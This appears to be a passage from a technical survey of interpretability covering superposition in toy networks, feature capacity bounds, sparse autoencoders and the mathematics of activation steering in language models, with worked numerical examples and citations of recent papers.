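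SAND makes the theory applicable to truthfulness by assuming what Park, Choe and Veitch had set out to define. Nguyen and Leng define a binary concept as a unit vector, so their framework can't detect whether truthfulness lacks a single direction. The formula returns a vector for any set of prompt pairs, even if their differences point in many directions. It also has no equivalent of causal separability, so it doesn't guarantee that adding the vector leaves other features unchanged. When the activations come from a middle layer, weighting them by the covariance of the unembedding vectors assumes that the unembedding geometry applies there too, which nobody has shown. The clustering parameter κ could provide a partial check, since a low value would indicate that the pairs' differences point in different directions.

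## Superposition: how more features than dimensions fit

A d-dimensional space can hold at most d vectors at right angles to one another. If every feature needed an orthogonal direction, LLaMA-2 7B could represent at most 4,096 features at a layer, which seems far too few for the people, places, topics and grammatical forms it can handle. Superposition fits in more features by letting their directions overlap, but the overlap causes interference, in which one feature produces a false reading of another. A network small enough to work through by hand shows when training produces superposition.

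### A toy model of storage

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress m features into d dimensions, with d smaller than m, and then to recover them. The input x is a list of m invented feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. High sparsity imitates ordinary text, where most tokens have nothing to do with any given person or topic. The network computes

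h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the representation vectors W₁, …, Wₘ, so Wx is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … from the definition of a linear representation. Entry i of Wᵀh is the dot product Wᵢ·h, which means that each representation vector also serves as the probe vector for its feature. The biases b are trained constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the average of

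Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how heavily an error on feature i counts. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU.

### What a feature gains and what it costs

Suppose that only feature i is active, with value 1, and that the biases are zero. Then h = Wᵢ. The linear model reads feature i as ‖Wᵢ‖², where the right answer is 1, and every other feature j as Wⱼ·Wᵢ, where the right answer is 0. Squaring these errors, weighting them by importance and adding them up for all the features gives

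Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The sum on the left shrinks as more features get vectors of full length, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. The sum on the right is interference, and it grows as the vectors overlap. For a linear model this formula gives the loss, up to a constant factor, even when many features are active at once, provided they are independent and equally variable. Sparsity therefore makes no difference to the best W.

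The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension, so each representation vector is a single number:

| W₁, W₂ | Loss without ReLU | Loss with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71, 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 2 | 0 |

Without the ReLU, the loss is 1 + (1 − W₁² − W₂²)², which is never below 1, the loss from storing one feature and dropping the other. If one feature is more important, the best solution is to store only that one. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to independent, equally important features. Any linear readout of m features from d dimensions has a total squared error of at least m − d, in units of one feature's variance, and storing d features while dropping the rest achieves this minimum.

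With the ReLU, opposite vectors work perfectly as long as the two features are never active at the same time. If feature 1 is active, h = 1 and the two dot products are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so negative interference causes no error here. Positive interference, as in the second row, still causes one.

The arrangement fails when both features are active. If both equal 1, then h = 1 − 1 = 0 and the network reads both as absent. Suppose each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. Both occur together with probability p², which produces two errors, so the average loss is 2p². Storing only one feature gives an average loss of p. At p = 0.05 that is 0.005 against 0.05, and superposition wins whenever p is below ½. (The threshold drops to ⅓ if the network that drops a feature always outputs that feature's average instead of zero.)

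Shi and colleagues add that no linear probe on this h can explain more than half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. A ReLU readout can therefore be almost perfect even when a linear probe does badly.

### The phase change

The threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If an error on feature 2 counts r times as much as one on feature 1, with r at most 1, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of rp, and sharing the dimension gives a loss of (1 + r)p². Sharing is better when p < r/(1 + r), which is ½ for equally important features and about 0.09 when r = 0.1. When p falls below this threshold, the better value of W₂ jumps from 0 to −1.

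Elhage and colleagues found such jumps in trained networks too. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which features were active from 100% to 1%, and trained ten networks at each setting. The second feature was either not represented, stored in superposition, or given the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. They call this a phase change because the best solution switches abruptly where the loss curves of two solutions cross. Shi and colleagues cite an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, who found a fourth outcome in a version without biases. When both features are important and frequent, both weights can settle near 0.71, and the network can't distinguish the features.

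The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, with their vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

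In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature orthogonal to all others scores 1. The scores clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to regular shapes: ¾ for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), ⅔ for a triangle, ½ for an opposite pair, ⅖ for a pentagon and ⅜ for a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions). The shapes occupied orthogonal subspaces, so features in different shapes didn't interfere with each other.

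Elhage and colleagues say this geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and think it may partly be a quirk of their set-up. Shi and colleagues' survey supports that caution. In a toy model with a different loss, Scherlis and colleagues found that features overlapped in one large block, rather than in the small shapes that the ReLU network forms. Whether features shared dimensions still depended on sparsity, or more exactly on feature values being concentrated in rare, large deviations from the average. There is little reason to look for pentagons in a language model, but the link between rarity and sharing dimensions holds for more than one choice of loss.

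### The pentagon, worked through

Place five unit vectors in a plane, 72° apart. Each has a cosine of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. If feature 1 is active with value 1, the five dot products are

(1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

The ReLU removes the two negative entries but leaves false readings of 0.309 for both neighbours. A bias of −0.309 on every feature removes those too, giving (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0), but it also weakens the true reading. The network can compensate by lengthening the vectors. With ‖Wᵢ‖² = 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, the neighbours' dot products are 1.447 × 0.309 = 0.447, which the bias cancels, and the true reading is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The network then exactly recovers any feature that is active alone with value 1. The trained pentagons that Elhage and colleagues found also extend beyond the unit circle.

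The correction distorts weaker signals. A lone feature with value 0.5 comes out as 1.447 × 0.5 − 0.447 = 0.28, and any value below 0.31 comes out as zero.

Errors can be worse when two features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 both have value 1, each cancels most of the other's signal, and the reading for each is 1.447 × (1 − 0.809) − 0.447, which is negative and becomes zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 1.447 × (0.309 + 0.309) − 0.447 = 0.447. The output therefore shows only feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the features that are present. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, two or more of the five coincide on only about 2% of inputs, so these errors add little to the training loss. The arrangement also depends on the features being about equally common. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five roughly 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution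 changed to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out.

### How many features fit

In a space with thousands of dimensions, like a language model's, even random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so it can hold far more nearly orthogonal vectors than a plane can. If each of a vector's d entries is randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, the dot product of two such vectors has an absolute value above μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). Since m vectors form about m²/2 pairs, every pair's dot product will probably stay below μ in absolute value once d is a little more than (4 ln m)/μ². For a fixed μ, the number of vectors can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

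But small overlaps add up. If k features with values of at most 1 are active, their combined interference with another feature's reading can reach kμ. To keep this below a tolerance ε, μ has to be at most ε/k, which raises the number of dimensions needed to about 4k² ln(m)/ε². With 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.5, this guarantees room for a million on/off features as long as no more than four are active at once. This guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With random signs, 100 active features would typically disturb a reading by only √100/√4,096, or about 0.16.

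Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that no other choice of vectors does much better. If aⱼ is the representation vector of feature j and bᵢ is the probe vector of feature i, the numbers bᵢ·aⱼ form an m × m table whose entries should be near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. Because the vectors are d-dimensional, the table has rank at most d, and by a known theorem, a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every sufficiently large group of features to show that each group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. They then use a counting argument to show that some feature has at least 2k such interferers. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, so activating those k together produces an error above ε.

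Non-linear decoding needs far fewer dimensions. A classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. The decoder searches all the lists of feature values that could have produced the activation and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The growth rates for a million features, without their unknown constant factors, compare as follows:

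| Decoding | Growth rate | k = 10 | k = 20 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | k ln(m/k) | 115 | 216 | 1.9 times |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 500 | 1,445 | 2.9 times |
| Linear, sufficient | k² ln m | 1,382 | 5,526 | 4 times |

Doubling k, the number of simultaneously active features, roughly doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear decoding and, when k is large, nearly quadruples those needed for linear decoding. The total number of features affects the required dimensions much less. At fixed k, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features a linear probe can handle.

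For on/off features, adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not remove the near-quadratic requirement. A ReLU never reverses the order of two scores, so if the resulting probe separates inputs with a feature from those without it, a plain threshold on the linear score does too. This is compatible with the ReLU helping so much in the toy model, because the two settings have different standards for error. Garg and colleagues require a correct answer on every input with up to k active features, while the toy network only has to achieve a low average error and can fail when features are active together.

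The theorem concerns the best possible arrangement and doesn't show that training finds it. It also doesn't imply that the next layer can use exponentially many features at once, since, as Garg and colleagues point out, a layer computes only one probe score per neuron. Computing new features is harder still. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for tasks where a network is given a list of feature pairs and must determine, for each pair, whether both features are present. Under that result's assumptions about depth and numerical precision, a network d neurons wide can handle every list of a given length only if that length is at most on the order of d²/log d pairs.

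### Which vectors have to be nearly orthogonal

When several features are active with values z₁, z₂ and so on, the reading of feature i is

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum covers the other features. For an accurate reading, bᵢ·aᵢ must be near 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ near 0. The angle between the representation vectors aᵢ and aⱼ doesn't appear in the formula at all.

Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. The probe vector (1, −1.33) for "cat" has a dot product of 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.8, 0.6). The probe vector (0, 1.67) for "happy" has dot products of 0 and 1 with the same two vectors, so both probes are exact even though the representation vectors overlap.

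Garg and colleagues show that this can be extreme even with many more features than dimensions. The construction starts with nearly orthogonal unit vectors cᵢ that serve as both representation and probe vectors. It then uses two more unit vectors, a\* and b\*, that are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ, adding 3a\* to every representation vector and 3b\* to every probe vector. If the overlaps are small enough, the readings barely change. But any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's representation vector has a cosine of about 0.1 with its own probe vector.

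Such arrangements need long vectors. If all the vectors have length one and the readings are nearly exact, each feature's two vectors, aᵢ and bᵢ, must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. A language model's vectors need not be that short, so the cosine between two representation vectors is weak evidence of interference. The interference is given by bᵢ·aⱼ, which also determines how far adding aⱼ as a steering vector shifts the reading of feature i.

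### Signs of superposition in language models

A trained language model doesn't come with a list of its features, so researchers can't count them and compare the total with the number of dimensions. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, first suggested superposition, but Shi and colleagues explain why they are weak evidence for it. If a network stores two features at right angles to each other but rotated 45° from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. Lecomte and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in small networks that had enough dimensions for every feature, because random starting weights had happened to assign several features to one neuron.

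Gurnee and colleagues found more specific evidence in the early layers of the Pythia language models, where some neurons responded to a particular two-word compound but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. Superposition predicts this pattern, but they didn't try to show that there were more features than neurons.

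If each token counts as a feature, features must overlap at the unembedding, because tokens far outnumber dimensions. When many directions are spread evenly over d dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/d, so loss that comes from interference should fall in proportion to 1/d. Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on open language models of different sizes and found that loss fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. However, Shi and colleagues note that the analysis doesn't measure intermediate layers and that a matching exponent doesn't establish the cause.

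### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store features in superposition, it should be possible to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations for this purpose. It computes

z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

where z has many more entries than h and σ is a ReLU or a similar function that sets most entries to zero. Training keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h while allowing few of the entries, called latents, to be active at once. Each column of D is a candidate representation vector and each row of U a candidate probe vector.

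These dictionaries have become very large. Shi and colleagues list one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the latter are ever active. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so these figures aren't counts of the model's features. The Claude dictionary accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations it was trained on, and many latents respond to things people can name.

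Models trained on board games provide a stricter test, because researchers know which features the latents should represent. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, their best autoencoders scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a transformer with random weights, so they clearly captured something the chess model had learned. But linear probes, which had the advantage of labelled examples, scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed some information that the model represented linearly.

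Some of the failures follow from the training objective. Suppose one feature is "starts with S" and another is "is the word *short*". The activation for *short* contains the vectors for both features. A dictionary whose latents match these features needs two active latents to reconstruct it, but a dictionary whose *short* latent has the sum of the two vectors needs only one and reconstructs it equally well. Because training favors fewer active latents, the "starts with S" latent can fail to activate on *short*. Chanin and colleagues found a case like this, which they call absorption, in Gemma-2-2B. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduced the measured rate of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, but also reduced explained variance by two percentage points.

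The training objective can also favour too many latents. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two features and showed that a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the objective than the best dictionary of two. So if a latent splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, this doesn't necessarily show that the model has finer features.

Good scores on standard tests don't rule out these problems. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the autoencoder at their random starting values, or barely let the dictionary vectors move, and trained only the rest. On a test of how well a written description predicts when a latent is active, these autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts in the model's output, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. But a frozen dictionary did much worse when Makelov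 and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents could control a specific grammatical task, so training the dictionary matters for some purposes.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions. A direction counted as recovered if a dictionary vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it. A third design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, recovery ranged from 7% to 43% depending on the design. The directions were in superposition by construction, so an autoencoder's failure to recover directions doesn't refute superposition. Good reconstruction doesn't confirm it either, since the designs that recovered almost no directions still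 reconstructed the activations fairly well.

An autoencoder with a ReLU computes each latent by applying a threshold to a linear score, so the near-quadratic limit of Garg and colleagues applies to it. The autoencoder may therefore miss on/off features that a search-based decoder could recover. Rajamanoharan and colleagues defend the simple design by arguing that a language model's own layers may be unable to use anything that takes a search to decode, but they do not test this.

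Even very wide dictionaries don't fully reconstruct activations. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the reconstruction error at several dictionary sizes and extrapolated that about 19% of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. They suggest that activations include a dense component that no sparse sum captures. Curved features could add to the error, since straight directions can only approximate them piece by piece. Autoencoders are therefore good evidence that activations contain many sparse, readable directions, but much weaker evidence about how many there are or whether the latents match them one to one.

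### Features that occur together

Most of the toy experiments used independent features, but features of real text are often correlated. Elhage and colleagues also tested a few simple cases of correlation. Their networks placed features that always occurred together at right angles when there was room and side by side otherwise. They placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference. When correlated features were also frequent, the network sometimes merged a pair into a single direction that represented their combined strength.

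*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) argues that this picture is incomplete because interference between correlated features can be useful. In the two-feature network, the weights (0.71, 0.71) were useless for independent features. But if both features always have the same value t, then h = 1.41t and each reading is 0.71 × 1.41t = t, which is correct. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from interference, and the network needs neither a ReLU nor sparsity.

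The same mechanism works for many features if their values vary together so closely that they lie in a d-dimensional subspace. The best linear network then projects onto that subspace, and the interference in the reading of feature i is exactly (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, the part of the signal that the feature's own short vector leaves out. Shorter vectors also incur a smaller penalty under weight decay, a common training method that penalizes the sum of squared weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires vectors of about length one, so their squared lengths add up to about m, compared with only d for the projection.

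Prieto and colleagues tested this on realistic correlations by giving the toy network text instead of invented features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, the representation vectors formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their two main axes of variation. In the same network, the vector for "Christmas" lined up with the one for "December", so the presence of "December" strengthened the signal for "Christmas".

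Researchers have found both such clusters and such circles in real language models, and neither fits the idea that training spreads features as far apart as possible. The experiment shows that word co-occurrence is enough to produce them in a small network, although a language model may also form them for other reasons. It also shows a way around the capacity limits, which apply to readings that must be correct for every combination of up to k features. When features are correlated, the readings only need to be correct for the combinations that occur.

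The drawback is an error that occurs only when the correlation breaks. In the two-feature example, an input with feature 1 at 1 and feature 2 at 0 gives h = 0.71, and the network outputs 0.5 for both features.

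## Why adding a vector changes the output

If the linear representation hypothesis and superposition both hold, adding a vector to an activation should shift the odds of the intended output by a steady amount and slightly shift the readings of many other features.

### At the last layer

The log-odds of one token over another equal λ·(γ₁ − γ₀), where λ is the last activation and γ₁ and γ₀ are the tokens' unembedding vectors. Replacing λ with λ + αv gives

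(λ + αv)·(γ₁ − γ₀) = λ·(γ₁ − γ₀) + αv·(γ₁ − γ₀)

so steering adds αv·(γ₁ − γ₀) to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. Suppose that v·(γ₁ − γ₀) = 0.8 and α = 5. The log-odds rise by 4, which multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. If the first token had a probability of 0.10 and the second 0.90, the odds go from 0.11 to 6.1, and the first token's probability becomes 0.86.

The same shift in log-odds raises a probability of 0.001 only to 0.05, but raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.98. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) when plotted against α, even though the log-odds follow a straight line.

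With more than two tokens, the vector raises the score of each token y by αv·γ(y). A token's probability grows only while its v·γ(y) is above the average for the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. As α increases, probability moves to the tokens with the highest v·γ(y), so this average rises and overtakes one token after another. In an invented case, a vector for joy has dot products of 0, 1 and 2 with the unembedding vectors of three tokens:

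| α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

When a model is steered towards joy, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely as the steering strength α increases, even though it is a joyful word. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that the probability of every token rises and falls this way, except for tokens with the highest or lowest v·γ(y). Their proof covers a simplified model that has learned its training probabilities perfectly. In that model, tokens that belong to the target concept peak at a higher strength than other tokens, so there is a range of α where the concept is prominent but a few words don't yet dominate. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same rise and fall. At very high strength,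 the most likely tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

Steering a perfectly trained model also makes its predictions worse on average, since they were already the best possible. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that for small α, the average loss rises by ½α² times the variance of v·γ(y) under the model's own predictions. Halving α therefore halves the shift in log-odds but reduces the increase in loss to a quarter. In real models, the loss on a million tokens of web text followed this U-shaped curve around α = 0.

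### At a middle layer

When a researcher adds the vector at a middle layer, it stays in the residual stream, but the later layers also compute new outputs from the changed activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final scores as

W · norm(h + αv + R(α))

where W is the unembedding, R(α) collects everything the later layers add, and norm is a step that rescales the activation to a standard length. Neither R nor norm is linear.

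For a small enough α, calculus still gives a linear approximation:

change in log-odds ≈ αv·g(h)

Here g(h) is the gradient, which lists how fast the log-odds change with each entry of the activation. In the last-layer formula, the gradient is γ₁ − γ₀ for every prompt. At a middle layer it depends on h, so v·g(h) has to be positive and roughly equal across prompts for one vector to work reliably. This dot product also has to stay roughly constant between h and h + αv for the effect to grow in proportion to α.

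The approximation holds for any smooth function, so by itself it is not evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis adds the claim that a single vector works for many prompts and over a useful range of strengths. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering needs only approximate or local linearity at the point of intervention, not linearity for every concept in every layer. If so, a successful steering experiment supports only the weak form of the hypothesis.

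### A test of the log-odds prediction

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether steering shifts the log-odds by an amount proportional to α and independent of the prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether each statement was something it would say, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They used 1,000 questions for each of five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. "Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would not have produced the persona.

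They steered with the difference in means at many strengths. They also varied the number of example answers in the prompt, N, up to 128, with every example in keeping with the persona. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is, in slightly different notation,

c + kα + gNᑫ

where c is the starting value, k is the effect of one unit of steering, and gNᑫ is the effect of the examples. The exponent q is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence about which persona to adopt, and steering as a change in the prior probability of that persona. The formula is a plain sum, though, so it would fit equally well if steering acted as a fixed amount of extra evidence.

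Because the effects add up, steering should change how many examples it takes to switch the model to the persona, which happens when the log-odds reach zero. With the invented values c = −4, k = 2, g = 1 and q = ½, the switch takes 16 examples without steering, 4 with α = 1, and 36 with α = −1.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to part of the data and predicted the model's answers at steering strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. A high correlation is expected here, since any two curves that climb from near 0 to near 1 over a similar range will correlate strongly. The correlation between predicted and actual tipping points was 0.97. This is a better test because the predictions would fail if the effect of steering depended heavily on the number of examples.

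The sigmoid held for strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, but it broke down when steering was too strong. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, which can hide prompts where steering fails. The result may not carry over to longer text, because a choice between two single tokens is the case closest to the last-layer theory.

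Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, examined whole answers. For each question they prepared one answer that expressed a concept and one that expressed its opposite, then steered Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct at a range of strengths (α). The log-odds of the first answer over the second rose almost linearly at small α, then flattened. The combined probability of the two answers, which they used to measure coherence, peaked near α = 0 and fell in both directions.

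Their explanation is that steering pushes activations out of the region they normally occupy, where later layers can no longer process them properly. With w for the concept's probe vector, the log-odds are

(w·h + αw·v) D(α) + b

At small strengths, D is close to 1 and the slope is w·v, the dot product of the probe vector with the steering vector. D then falls towards 0 as the activation leaves its normal region. This formula explained more than 95% of the variance in most settings. But Xu and colleagues fitted the shape of D to the same curves, using up to six adjustable constants, rather than calculating it from the activations. The fit is therefore better evidence that the curves start straight and later flatten than it is for the proposed cause.

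### Side effects

The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues contains a term for interference from other features, which they drop on the assumption that directions barely overlap. Superposition gives a way to estimate it. If aᵢ is the representation vector of the steered feature and bⱼ is the probe vector of another feature, steering changes the reading of feature j to

bⱼ·(h + αaᵢ) = bⱼ·h + α(bⱼ·aᵢ)

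so the side effect is the strength times the overlap.

Suppose that aᵢ is a unit vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and that 100,000 other features have random unit probe vectors. Their overlaps with aᵢ then follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/64. Roughly 0.27% of the overlaps, or 270, are more than three standard deviations from zero. With α = 8, the readings of those 270 features shift up or down by more than 0.37. The reading of the steered feature rises by 8 if its own probe vector matches aᵢ.

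A shift of 0.37 may do no harm. In the pentagon network of Elhage and colleagues, a negative bias followed by a ReLU removed false readings of about this size. If later layers of a language model similarly ignore any reading below 0.5, most absent features stay absent at α = 8. The protection fails abruptly at higher strengths:

| α | Overlap needed to reach 0.5 | In standard deviations | Absent features that reach it |
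|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.063 | 4 | about 3 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 2 | about 2,300 |
| 32 | 0.016 | 1 | about 16,000 |

In a toy model with an invented threshold, doubling α from 8 to 16 produces about 700 times as many false features. This could explain why steered text often stays fluent up to a certain strength and then becomes incoherent. Real activations contain interference even before steering, so some readings are already close to the threshold, which would make the collapse more gradual.

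Related features can have vectors that are more closely aligned than random directions, as "Christmas" and "December" did in the network of Prieto and colleagues. Adding one such vector directly strengthens the other feature, so the side effect can be much larger than 1/64 per unit of strength.

The steering vector itself is usually a bigger problem, because a difference in means rarely isolates one feature. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, write each activation as a sum of more features than dimensions, plus noise. If feature k has an average strength of μₖ⁺ in the examples with the property and μₖ⁻ in those without it, the difference in means is

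v = Σ (μₖ⁺ − μₖ⁻) aₖ

The vector includes every feature whose average differs between the two sets, whether or not the researcher intended it. If the cheerful examples score 0.5 higher on informality, steering with α = 8 raises informality by 4, over ten times the 0.37 above. Features with the same average in both sets contribute nothing, even if they vary more in one set. Matching the examples carefully can therefore limit side effects more than using a space with more dimensions.

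### Strength and activation length

Even if v overlapped with no other feature, a large α would damage the output because of normalisation. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries, giving every activation the same length, and then multiplies each entry by a trained constant. Attention heads and feed-forward networks receive the normalised activation, in which the other components shrink when one grows.

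Adding α times a unit vector at right angles to an activation of length 10 gives a new length of √(100 + α²). After normalisation, the original content keeps 10/√(100 + α²) of its strength, which is 78% at α = 8 and 32% at α = 30. The steered component is proportional to α/√(100 + α²), which levels off as α grows. Normalisation alone could therefore produce some of the flattening that Xu and colleagues attribute to activations leaving their normal region.

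Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if a researcher steers every token position, the final scores approach W·norm(v) as α grows, regardless of the prompt. Later layers can't correct this because their inputs are also normalised, so their outputs stay bounded while αv keeps growing. In experiments, the loss levelled off at high strengths, as this result predicts.

No formula gives the best α in advance, so researchers search for it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a search over whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, with five questions for each setting. The search picks the setting at which the model expresses the trait most strongly while keeping an average coherence score of at least 75, then refines the strength in steps of 0.1. Researchers can't choose α from the length of the difference in means either, because *What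 Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between that length and how well steering worked across 50 behaviours.

There may be no single best α, since a strength that is too weak for one input can be too strong for another. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) recalculate α at every layer and token position. They first measure how far activations with the target behaviour usually lie from their average, taking into account that activations vary more in some directions than in others. They then use the largest α that keeps the steered activation within the range covering 95% of those examples. In all six models they tested, this steered better than two fixed-strength versions when averaged over seven datasets. The gain is evidence that the constant shift in the log-odds formula is an idealisation.

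### Rotating instead of adding

Activations also differ in length, and those in the residual stream tend to grow longer from layer to layer. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns an activation of length 5 by 45°, but one of length 50 by only about 6°. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) therefore proposes rotating the activation towards or away from the steering direction while keeping its length. The paper argues that RMSNorm makes direction matter much more than length to later layers. An angle also has the same geometric meaning at every layer, unlike α.

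Their method rotates within a plane fixed in advance. A simpler version uses the plane that contains both the activation and the steering direction. If v̂ is the steering direction as a unit vector, u is the unit vector along the rest of the activation, and r is the activation's length, rotating to a chosen cosine c gives

r(c v̂ + √(1 − c²) u)

For example, the activation (3, 4) has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with v̂ = (1, 0). Rotating it to a cosine of 0.8 gives (4, 3). Adding 2.33v̂ instead gives (5.33, 4), which points in the same direction as (4, 3) but has length 6.67. Normalisation removes the difference in length, so at that token position, rotating the activation and adding a suitable multiple of v̂ give the next layer the same normalised input.

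Addition changes only one dimension, which undermines Vu and Nguyen's further claim that rotation interferes less with other features because it changes only two. In the example, addition leaves the second entry at 4, while rotation reduces it to 3. With superposition, both methods also shift the reading of any feature whose probe vector overlaps with the change, so confining the change to a plane doesn't prevent interference with features outside it.

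*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tests the direction and length of activations separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes trained on activations rescaled to length one detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as accurately as probes trained on the original activations. Probes trained only on the length did little better than chance. This supports the premise that an activation's direction represents the concept.

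A steered activation may work better if it is longer than the original. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a fixed cosine with the steering direction, then multiplied their length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. At a cosine of 0.7, the strongest steering they tried, a factor of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison. Modest increases in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. Since 1.2 was the largest factor they tested, the best one may be higher. Ordinary addition also lengthens an activation. If the steering vector is at a right angle to the activation, adding enough of it to reach a cosine of 0.7 multiplies the length by 1/√(1 − 0.49), or 1.4.

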